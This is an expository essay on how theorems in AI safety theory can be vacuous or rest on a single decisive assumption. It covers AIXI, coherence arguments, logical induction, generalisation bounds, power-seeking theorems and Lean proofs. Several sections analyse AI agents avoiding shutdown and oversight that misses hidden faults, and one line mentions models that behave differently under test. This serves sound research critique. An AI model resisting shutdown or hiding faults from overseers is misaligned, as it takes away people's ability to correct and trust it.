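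Long-run guarantees of this sort can still be weaker than they sound. Leike and Hutter noted that an agent can satisfy one by falling into a trap, a part of the environment with very low rewards and no way out, because no policy could do better from there. Leike therefore also studied environments in which an agent can recover from its mistakes. In those environments, the gap between the Thompson sampler's average reward per step and the best policy's shrinks towards zero.

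Recent papers still repeat the empty result. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes AIXI as "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists the same two properties among AIXI's "nice optimality results", though it acknowledges that a bad prior can stop AIXI from converging on optimal behaviour.

Self-optimisation has the opposite fault. An agent is self-optimising if, roughly, its reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class. Hutter proved that AIXI-like agents are self-optimising in any class where at least one policy is, but no policy is in the class of all computable environments. Hutter designed AIXI for that class, and every policy has the other property there, so neither property distinguishes AIXI from any other policy. If the theorems were false, somebody would probably have corrected the citations by now, but they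 are true, so people can keep repeating them without making a mathematical error.

### Every behaviour maximises something

A more influential argument had the same problem. Many writers on AI risk have held that a sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes. Otherwise, they argue, it would lose out by its own standards, like someone who pays for a series of trades and ends up with what they had at the start. They add that such an AI would be dangerous, because having more resources and not being switched off would help it achieve almost any goal.

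The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that calling an agent a maximiser doesn't narrow down how it will behave. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out the objection before answering it. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that, for every history of what the robot has done and seen, assigns 1 to whatever it does next and 0 to anything else. The same construction works for every policy, because it doesn't depend on anything about twitching.

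Writing down this utility function requires already knowing everything the robot will do, so the function can't help predict its behaviour. The twitching robot is also harmless, so if it counts as a utility maximiser, being one can't be what makes an AI dangerous. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, examined the dispute further and found Shah broadly correct, though Ngo later lost confidence in two of the definitions used to reach that conclusion.

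Shah wanted people to base their arguments on goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that seems aimed at some result, and to say why they expect it from AI systems. He didn't conclude that AI is safe. Some defenders of the original argument think it is easy to explain why AI systems would be goal-directed, because developers train them by grading the outcomes of what they do, and a system that ran in circles would get poor grades. That argument is reasonable, but it is about training. Other defenders read the original claim more narrowly, to mean that if an agent has goals, then expected utility is the right way to model it. On that reading, whether an AI will have goals is a separate question.

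### Probability and prediction

Grace accepts that no behaviour is impossible for a utility maximiser, but replies that what matters is which behaviours become more likely. She is right that a theory can have content without ruling anything out. Suppose a theory gives a 91% chance to the household robot breaking three vases next month, and 1% to each of the nine other numbers from zero to nine. It excludes none of the ten, yet if three vases break, its odds go up by a factor of about nine against a theory that treats all ten numbers as equally likely. But somebody has to specify which outcomes are likely, and Shah's construction doesn't help with that.

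Grace gets her probabilities from what goes on inside the agent. She imagines an assistant that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. It now pays $6, which is $1 more than its first offer, and the owner can't go to the morning classes. An observer can always say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if the mechanism that produces its choices weighs money against gym access inconsistently, the assistant has a reason to change, and the people who built it have a reason to change it.

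She guesses that such changes usually make an agent less wasteful, and therefore better at whatever it was already pursuing, and that they rarely produce an agent devoted to one exact pattern of twitches. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and she notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of it.

Ronny Fernandez also thinks that Shah's argument is technically sound, but in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez asks whether treating a system as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. A program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the twitching robot. A program that models the whole world and picks whichever action scores highest on the robot's made-to-measure utility function would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program, however, is far easier to predict by asking which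 move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. By this test, the chess program counts as goal-directed and the twitching robot doesn't.

Fernandez's definition has content because it sorts cases, but people questioned whether it sorts them usefully. Shah pointed out that many people's best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. Another commenter doubted that the definition would help with a new AI design. One would have to work out how the design behaves to find out whether it is best modelled as a maximiser, and anyone who can do that can check directly whether it would deceive people.

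The definition also has a milder form of AIXI's problem. Which of two programs is shorter depends on the programming language. Fernandez answers that changing the language can shift the comparison only by a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. In a language with a one-word command for modelling the world, the definition might no longer classify the chess program and the twitching robot differently.

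### Utility over states

One way to give the claim content is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. Suppose it must assign a number to each state of the world, regardless of how that state came about. Consider a robot that can hold one of three objects, A, B or C, and strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function u for this robot would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because u(A) can't be greater than itself. So not every agent maximises a utility function over states, and the claim that a particular agent does so rules out cyclic preferences like these.

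A utility function over states can represent only some patterns of strict preference. Three states make three pairs, and an agent can strictly prefer one member of each pair in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Six of these are rankings, which a utility function can represent, and the other two are cycles, which it can't. With ten states there are 45 pairs and 2^45 possible patterns, of which only about one in ten million is a ranking. If utility can depend on the whole history, the restriction disappears, because "A, after giving up B" and "A, after giving up C" count as different outcomes and each can have its own utility.

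Restricting utility to states also excludes sensible behaviour. Grace describes someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If utility depends only on location, the traveller has wasted their money, when in fact they just wanted to visit Paris for a while.

What counts as part of the state also matters. The robot with cyclic preferences would pay a coin to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, which leaves it with the object it started with and three fewer coins. But if the state includes the number of coins, this behaviour fits a utility function that assigns higher values to having fewer coins. To exclude the robot, we have to assume that it would rather keep its coins. That may be obvious for most agents, but it is an assumption about what the agent wants, and it has to come from outside the theorem.

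### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), raised a separate objection. The usual argument relies on theorems that supposedly prove that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Thornley checked the theorems cited for this claim and found that none of them proves it.

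In the best-known theorem, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem does not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do, since a Dutch book is a set of bets certain to lose money, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes two of the axioms.

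One of those two is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In Thornley's example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, and still prefer neither if the egg came with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It isn't indifference, because the extra dollar would make an exactly indifferent person prefer the egg. No utility function can represent the gap, since if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with a dollar would have a higher one.

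Such a person looks easy to exploit. Someone could offer them the egg with a dollar and, if they decline, a choice between the album and the egg alone. They might decline the first offer, then pick the egg alone, and end up a dollar worse off than if they had accepted. Thornley replies that they can avoid this by never choosing anything strictly worse than an option they already turned down. Under this rule, they would take the album after declining the egg with a dollar. Thornley shows that the rule never makes them act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are transitive (if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer X to Z) and they can foresee the choices ahead.

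Defenders of completeness object that the egg with a dollar is no longer available at the second choice, so it shouldn't affect what is rational. They may be right about rationality, but the argument about AI requires that advanced systems won't in fact follow a rule that takes past options into account, and no theorem shows this.

Shah's claim that every agent can pass for a maximiser is about behaviour, while Thornley's claim that some agents can't be represented as one is about preferences, so they don't contradict each other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem excludes some combinations of preferences, so it is informative for someone who knows the agent's preferences. It doesn't exclude any behaviour for someone who sees only the agent's actions and lets utility depend on whole histories.

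### A criterion that most reasoners fail

Logical induction grew out of the same tradition of betting arguments, but it has far more content. It addresses how confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory gives an unusable answer because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π follows from arithmetic just as surely as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a perfect reasoner would have to be equally certain of both without doing any calculation.

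*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every statement, and a share in a statement is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, counting every valuation of its shares that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

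Many reasoners fail this. Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk. After that, each share it holds is worth 50 cents more than it paid, so its profit reaches $50 by day 100 and keeps growing.

A more careful reasoner might price every statement at zero until a proof appears, then raise the price to a dollar. This reasoner is eventually right about everything provable, but it also fails. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run. Each day, a trader can write down the claim that the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on that day's input and get a share for free, because no proof has appeared yet. Every share will eventually be worth a dollar. To avoid being exploited, a logical inductor has to learn the pattern and price such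 claims near a dollar on the day they are written, perhaps centuries before the program finishes.

The prices of related statements also have to be consistent. Suppose at least one of two statements must be true, but neither can be proved on its own. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 50 cents and be sure that together they are worth at least a dollar.

### Why it wasn't obvious that one could exist

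A demanding criterion is useless if nothing can meet it, and this one might have been impossible to meet. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people had wanted from a good reasoner about logic, and some of them conflict. For example, no computable method can both have fully consistent beliefs in the limit and become certain of a general law as it sees more instances of that law.

Self-reference causes another problem, for example when a statement is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders can make large profits by buying it below 50 cents, when it is true, or by selling it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. If a trader can switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, no price prevents these profits.

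Garrabrant and colleagues got around this by requiring that a trader's orders change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. They combined all the efficient traders into one large trader, taking more of them into account each day, and showed how to compute prices from which this combined trader gains nothing worthwhile. So a computable logical inductor exists for any process of deduction. They aimed only for computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more of the 17 properties followed. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, describes the criterion as "gratifyingly strong".

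The guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as time goes to infinity. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so one that priced everything at 50 cents for the first million days would still qualify. The criterion therefore excludes a lot over an infinite future, but nothing that anyone could observe by a fixed date. Romer objected to the same thing in Lucas and Moll's model of economic growth. For logical induction, the inventors raised the objection first, and called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

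Even so, the work settled an open question, and others have since taken it up. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses the corresponding problem for decisions by developing a theory of rational choice for agents that can't work out every logical consequence of what they know. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) suggests that an AI agent that hasn't yet proved whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate could use logical induction to judge how likely it is to do so.

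### The trivial-case test

The trivial-case test, which tries out an idle or obviously bad system, exposes each of these problems.

| Condition | System to try | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal across all computable environments | A robot that never moves | Yes |
| Maximises some utility function over histories | A robot that twitches | Yes |
| Maximises some utility function over the states A, B and C | A robot that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | No |
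| Is a logical inductor | A reasoner that prices everything at 50 cents forever | No |
| Has prices on the first million days that a logical inductor could have | The same reasoner | Yes |

A bad system can satisfy a condition that isn't vacuous. A robot that never moves satisfies "never knocks over a vase", but clumsy robots don't. The next step is to see why the bad system qualified, and whether the reason depends on anything particular to that system. The idle robot qualifies because it doesn't move, which isn't true of other robots. Leike and Hutter's proof uses no fact about the particular policy, and Shah's construction uses no fact about twitching. The conditions are vacuous because both arguments work for every policy.

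The reader can also look for a system that meets the condition, since a theorem about systems that can't exist is just as empty. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a logical inductor to show that their condition can be met. If the author leaves a choice open, such as the universal machine, what counts as a state, or the date by which a guarantee takes effect, the reader can try a different one and see whether the verdict changes.

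Passing one round of the test may not be enough. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines a proposal to call a system goal-directed if the hypothesis that it is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour well. If a mouse can't reach any cheese, wandering at random gets it as much cheese as anything else would, so the mouse seems to qualify as pursuing cheese, and so does a stone. To prevent this, the proposal includes a result that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it has no power to affect. But the paper alters the example and finds that whether the result rules it out depends on what "affect" means.

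Such a fix can also exclude too much. A mouse that scratches at a glass wall with cheese behind it can't affect whether it gets the cheese, so by this rule it isn't trying to get the cheese.

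## Assumptions that carry the conclusion

A theorem can pass the trivial-case test even if its conclusion depends entirely on one premise that nobody has checked. An assumption is decisive if the conclusion fails without it, and every informative theorem has at least one. A decisive assumption becomes a problem when the author doesn't mention it, or when it is about as hard to achieve as the theorem's conclusion.

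To look for assumptions that carry the conclusion, a reader can relax each premise so that it holds only to a degree, write that degree into the mathematics as a number, and recompute the conclusion. Many premises turn out to matter only a little, but sometimes a small change in one of these numbers makes the guarantee disappear.

### An invented stability theorem

The following "alignment stability theorem" is an illustration, though a language model could write it in seconds. Let M be the share of an AI system's decisions that its developers would reject if they understood them. Drift adds to M at a constant rate d, and overseers correct bad decisions in proportion to how many there are, at a rate k:

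dM/dt = d − kM

M falls when it is above d/k, because correction outpaces drift, and rises when it is below, so it settles at d/k from any starting point. With time in months, d = 0.02 and k = 0.4, the limit is 0.05, and a system that starts with half its decisions bad is down to 5.4% after a year. The author concludes that continuous oversight keeps the system 95% aligned forever.

The algebra is correct, and the claim isn't vacuous, because it rules out a system that keeps getting worse under this kind of oversight. The starting point doesn't affect the limit, and doubling the drift doubles the limit to 0.10, which is worse but not disastrous. The term kM is more serious, because it implies that the overseers correct all misalignment, including any they can't see. If a share h of the bad decisions is invisible to them, correction acts only on (1 − h)M, and the limit becomes d/(k(1 − h)).

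| Invisible share h | Where M settles | Bad decisions the overseers see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the theorem guarantees that at most all of the decisions will be bad, which is true of any system.

The right-hand column never changes because the overseers see (1 − h)M, which always equals d/k. A developer's monitoring data could therefore match the theorem perfectly for years while the system gets half its decisions wrong.

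Even the corrected formula is optimistic, because it keeps h constant, which requires hidden faults to keep coming to light as new ones appear. If one new fault in ten is a kind that overseers never notice, those faults accumulate at 0.002 a month without levelling off. They would take about 21 years to affect more than half of all decisions, but the guarantee would no longer hold forever.

To estimate h, developers could plant faults and count how many the overseers catch. If the overseers catch 10 out of 100, h is about 0.9, or higher if real faults are better hidden than planted ones. This experiment would do more for the guarantee than any further mathematics. The theorem needed oversight that can see everything, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to build. Demski complained that AI-written proofs assume the conclusion in one of their steps, and here most of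 the conclusion is assumed in a single term.

### Bounds above 100%

Learning theorists have long quantified this problem, and they use "vacuous" as a technical term. A model's generalisation gap is its error rate on new examples minus its error rate on the examples it learned from. A generalisation bound is a theorem that caps this gap. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a cap above 100% is vacuous.

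One of the simplest bounds comes from counting models. Take a single model, chosen before anyone looks at the data. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error on n random examples understates its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). There are at most 2^b models that someone can describe in b bits, so the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most 2^b times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

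gap ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every model on the list, including whichever one the training picks.

Suppose there are 60,000 examples and δ is 0.05. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to describe, and its bound is about 1,360%. The bound falls below 100% if the network is compressed to less than about 173,000 bits, and at 10,000 bits it is about 24%. A network compressed to 10,000 bits that gets 2% of its training examples wrong will then, with 95% confidence, get no more than 26% of new ones wrong. Without compression, it would take 192 million examples to bring the bound down to 24%.

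One decisive assumption of this theorem is that the researchers fix the scheme for describing models before they see the data. If they train first and then adopt a scheme in which the finished network has a one-bit name, b = 1 and the formula gives a cap of about 0.6% for any network, even one that memorised the 60,000 answers and guesses at everything else. The formula is correct, but it doesn't apply with that value of b because they chose the scheme after seeing the data.

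Bounds on neural networks' error were mostly far above 100% until 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed useful ones for networks with hundreds of thousands of weights. Their method didn't need to specify a trained network's weights exactly, because small changes to them often make little difference. They searched for a broad region of good weights and bounded the average error of networks drawn from it. For one network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, the bound was about 16%, and the measured error was about 3%.

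*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such bounds for pretrained language models, using a method that made models of nearly a billion parameters extremely compressible. Larger models compressed better and got better bounds. But the compressed models wrote poor text, as *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) pointed out. The later paper counts tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents, so the sample is far larger and the models need less compression. Tokens in a document aren't independent, so the proof uses martingales, which let each token depend on the ones before it. This produced bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a model in actual use. The bounds are easy to misread, however, because a martingale argument compares the loss on each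 token with the expected loss given the preceding text, which isn't the same as the expected loss on a new document.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) makes b smaller in another way, by bounding the choice of prompt instead of the choice of model. Even a prompt can have too many alternatives when data is scarce. A 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 312 bits to specify, and with 100 examples the formula above gives a cap of 1.05. To address this, the paper uses a more informative prior, which in effect gives plausible prompts shorter descriptions. If that brought the prompt down to 60 bits, the cap would be 0.47.

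A non-vacuous bound can still establish very little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures loss in bits, and guessing blindly from the vocabulary of GPT-2 Small gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. The bound for this model is 14.84 bits with a calibration sample of 200,000, which counts as non-vacuous, but 20.11 bits with a sample of 32,000, which is vacuous. A loss of 14.84 bits corresponds to choosing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens, compared with 50,000 for a blind guess. The model's measured loss, 7.37 bits, corresponds to about 165. So the better bound shows that the model does at least slightly better than blind guessing, but leaves open nearly everything a user would want to know.

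By July 2026, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) had extended this line of work to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For alignment, though, the size of the bound is often less of a problem than the simple bound's assumption that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. If a household robot learned only from afternoons when its owner was at home, a cap of 1% does not apply to nights when the owner is away. A model that can tell a test from real use breaks the assumption in the most worrying way, because the tests then differ from real use in something the model reacts to, and compression cannot correct for that difference.

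### One end state against three

The best-known theorems about dangerous AI behaviour also depend on a choice of how to count. Suppose a robot has two possible actions. One shuts it down for good, and the other lets it enter a house and stay forever in any one of three rooms. Each of these four end states has a reward. If nothing favours any of them in advance, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are in the house, so a robot that always goes for the highest reward avoids shutdown 75% of the time.

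*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) generalises this argument to environments with finitely many states, where the agent can see which state it is in and gets a reward that depends on that state. Its central claim is that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. The paper defines "most" by counting over all the ways of reassigning any given reward function's numbers to the states. If the four rewards are 10, 5, 1 and 0, there are 24 assignments, of which 18 give the 10 to a room and 6 give it to shutdown.

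The count involves no probabilities. Reading 18 out of 24 as a 75% chance assumes that the assignments are equally likely, but according to a footnote in the paper, some may be more likely than others in practice.

The theorem is substantive because it doesn't follow from the definition of power alone. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward an agent can achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state with one available end state has a power of 1/2, and a state with three has 3/4. Turner conceded in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that one early result linking optimality to power-seeking was "a bit tautological". But the later paper contains a counterexample to the general claim that optimal agents tend to seek power. One road leads to three end states, and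 another leads more directly to two of them. The first road gives more power, but the second is optimal for two thirds of goals because the first would be a detour. The theorem therefore needs conditions, such as a fork whose branches the agent can't reach in any other way, and it is a claim about the environments that meet them.

Here is what happens at the robot's fork when the other assumptions change.

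| Assumption | Chance that the robot avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| It picks the best end state, and all four are equally likely to be best | 75% |
| It picks the worst end state instead | 75% |
| It picks an end state at random | 75% |
| It tosses a coin between the two actions | 50% |
| It picks the best, and shutdown is 3 times as likely to be best as any one room | 50% |
| The same, but 27 times as likely | 10% |

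Optimality matters less than the paper's title suggests. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Suppose that for every setting of an agent's goals that leads it to choose shutdown, n different swaps of those goals would each make it choose something else, and that the resulting settings are all different. Then at least n times as many settings lead away from shutdown as towards it. In the example of the four end states, n is 3. The condition covers agents that are far from optimal, including one that ignores its goals and picks an end state at random, which few people would describe as seeking anything. It doesn't cover an agent that always chooses the same action.

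Symmetry is the decisive assumption. If shutdown is w times as likely to be the best end state as any one room, the chance of avoiding it is 3/(3 + w). Training can change w, since developers choose rewards in the hope of making some goals more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this but added that it may still be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage the bad behaviour.

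A defender can reply that the real world has far more than three rooms. With 1,000 rooms the chance is 1,000/(1,000 + w), so even at w = 27 the robot avoids shutdown 97% of the time. This is a good reply if w stays the same as the number of rooms grows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, in effect denies that w stays the same. His example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. Adding blackmail and murder greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't give him values by shuffling them among outcomes. If training teaches an AI to disvalue harm in general, w rises with the number of harmful options.

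Thorstad also reverses the result without changing anything that matters physically. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the robot's fork offered nine separate sheep-counting states on one side and three rooms on the other, the robot would choose Dreamland 75% of the time. A defender could accept this, but then developers could remove the danger by offering every AI a Dreamland. The defender could instead say, surely correctly, that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. But then the number of states isn't a guide to what the agent values, and the original argument relied on that number.

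Thorstad's case against symmetry is stronger than his case for optimism. To show that AI systems understand human values, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a system will do when it acts on its own. His argument is stronger when he notes that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjectured a link between the two, in which an agent accumulates resources at others' expense.

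### Putting training into the theorem

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to replace the arbitrary reward function with a goal that comes from training. They considered every goal that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers always put the coin at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

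The agent then meets an unfamiliar situation in which it can shut down or continue. Shutdown gives its reward once, whereas the agent can return to certain other states repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, the reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for any of those other states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those states gives a different goal that also fits the training but favours continuing. With n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is again 75% for n = 3.

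This is progress, because the theorem now accounts for what the agent learned. But it still relies on symmetry, now in situations the agent never saw, because Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random among all the goals that fit. They also assume that training included neither the shutdown state nor any state the agent could reach from the new situation. If developers had shut the agent down during training, swapping the rewards might no longer give a goal that fits, and the proof would fail. The agent might still resist shutdown, but this theorem would give no reason to expect it.

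A less obvious assumption is that no reward is negative. Without it, an agent that loses points in every state has a reason to prefer shutdown. Suppose the agent loses 1 point once for shutting down and 2 points on every visit to the only other available state. Shutdown is better. If the two penalties are swapped, shutdown is still better over a long future, because the agent loses 2 points once instead of 1 point on every visit.

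Turner became more cautious about applying these results. The first paper warned that its results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. In a footnote to the second, Turner and Tadepalli say they are speaking "somewhat loosely" when they treat reward functions as descriptions of a trained agent's goals. Rewards change a network's behaviour during training, but reward doesn't necessarily become the network's goal. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment, though he still values the later theorems.

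### Chameleons and mathiness

Economists have argued for decades about conclusions that people keep relying on even when the assumptions behind them don't hold. In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) uses the title term for models whose assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to it anyway. They often begin as what he calls bookshelf models, exercises in reasoning that nobody has yet tied to reality. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes a passage describing how such a model uses terms that seem to refer to real things and makes assumptions that aren't quite unrealistic enough for readers to dismiss it at once. Somebody then draws a policy lesson from it, and when critics attack the assumptions, defenders can retreat to saying that it is only a model.

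The stability theorem could easily become a chameleon model, meaning a theoretical model whose conclusions are applied to the real world without checking its assumptions. Its equation also describes the water level in a leaking bathtub with the tap running, but words like "drift" and "oversight" are enough to make people read it as advice about deploying an AI.

Pfleiderer also warns of theoretical cherry-picking, where someone decides on a result and then looks for assumptions that produce it. If a company wants misalignment to settle at 1% instead of 5%, it can set d to 0.004 and call that a modelling choice. Readers see only the assumptions that worked. With a language model, finding such assumptions takes almost no effort, since anyone can ask it for conditions under which their scheme is safe.

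Romer's complaint about mathiness overlaps with this but puts more of the blame on authors. According to Equitable Growth's *Noah Smith, Paul Romer, “Mathiness”, and Baking the Politics into the Microfoundations…*, Romer objects to economists who restrict their assumptions in advance to guarantee a political result and then hide this behind irrelevant algebra, not to simple models or mathematics. In his field, the restriction was perfect competition. A chameleon, by contrast, can come from an honest author whose readers forget the caveats.

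By that standard the power-seeking papers aren't mathiness, because their authors state the assumptions and point out several weaknesses. The slogan "most AI systems would resist shutdown" can still be a chameleon. In the theorem, "most" refers to permutations of a reward function, but the slogan sounds like a forecast about systems companies will build.

Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of unrealistic models in 1953, when he argued that economists should judge a model by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. In one of his examples, assuming that each leaf on a tree seeks the most sunlight helps predict where leaves grow, even though leaves don't seek anything. The mathbabe blog post *Chameleon models* (2014) replies that it depends on what people use the model for, and that assumptions matter more as the stakes rise. Anyone can also check a prediction about leaves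 by looking at a tree, but a theorem about superintelligent agents has no record of successful predictions to make up for its assumptions. Pfleiderer rejects the idea that models deserve equal standing until somebody runs a definitive test, and in alignment that test may come too late to be useful.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes a better defence. A theorem due to I. J. Good shows that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off on average. Information is almost never free, but the theorem is still useful because the price shows how far a case is from the idealisation. If a piece of information would be worth $10 to someone when free, it is still worth buying at $3 but not at $12.

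Tarsney treats symmetry as a description of our ignorance, not of how training works. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to think it prefers one outcome to another. From this, Tarsney proves that if one of two options makes possible everything the other does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. But real choices are seldom like that. Each option usually rules out something the other would have allowed, and then the options often can't be ranked by power. Tarsney expects the result to be more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

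Read this way, the 75% at the robot's fork is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the robot. It isn't an estimate of how trained robots behave, and it should change as soon as there is evidence about what training does to w. Krakovna and Kramar ask other researchers to relax and investigate several assumptions, including the random choice of a goal.

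## What a machine-checked proof does and does not settle

Deciding whether a theorem's assumptions hold takes experiments or judgment, but a computer can check whether its conclusion follows from them. In Lean, an author writes the definitions, statement and proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel verifies each step. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so when the author is a language model, readers don't have to ask whether it understood the problem or hid a gap in a hard step. They need to trust only the kernel, which is small enough for experts to review.

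Several major results of 2026 come with proofs of this kind. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists ten open problems that OpenAI's model Astra solved in August, all with Lean proofs. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials that dates from 1939. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) reports that others checked the counterexample within hours in Lean and in a second proof checker, Isabelle, against a statement registered in advance. In November, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof is about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. A referee who read one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 140 years to read it.

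Unchecked proofs are less reliable. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified. Liu reports that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. The kernel catches any sign error in a proof. Human authors need this help too. In *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) cite a study suggesting that a significant fraction of the proofs in good journals have significant gaps.

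### What the kernel certifies

When Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement in the file. Lean's kernel cannot check whether that statement matches what its author claims in ordinary words, a property called fidelity, because it has no access to those words.

Suppose a theory of AI oversight assumes on page 3 that the monitor flags every harmful act. On page 20, to explain why people should review the monitor's work, it assumes that some harmful act goes unflagged. Each assumption looks reasonable on its own page. Here they are together in Lean:

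```
theorem no_harm (Act : Type) (Harmful Flagged : Act → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ a, Harmful a → Flagged a)
    (h2 : ∃ a, Harmful a ∧ ¬ Flagged a) :
    ∀ b, ¬ Harmful b :=
  let ⟨a, harmful, unflagged⟩ := h2
  absurd (h1 a harmful) unflagged
```

Line h1 is the assumption from page 3, and h2 is the one from page 20. The next line states the conclusion, that no act is harmful. The last two lines prove it by taking the unflagged harmful act that h2 provides, using h1 to conclude that the monitor flagged it, and deriving the conclusion from the contradiction. The same two lines would prove that the robot never breaks a vase, or that it breaks every vase. The kernel correctly accepts all of these theorems, since no monitor satisfies both assumptions.

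A formal statement can also be empty because it is true of everything. Suppose a robot may spend $100 a month, and somebody proves in Lean that the amount left in its budget never falls below zero. If the amounts are stored as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean computes 100 − 500 as 0, because no natural number is below zero. Every robot therefore satisfies the theorem, including one that spends $500.

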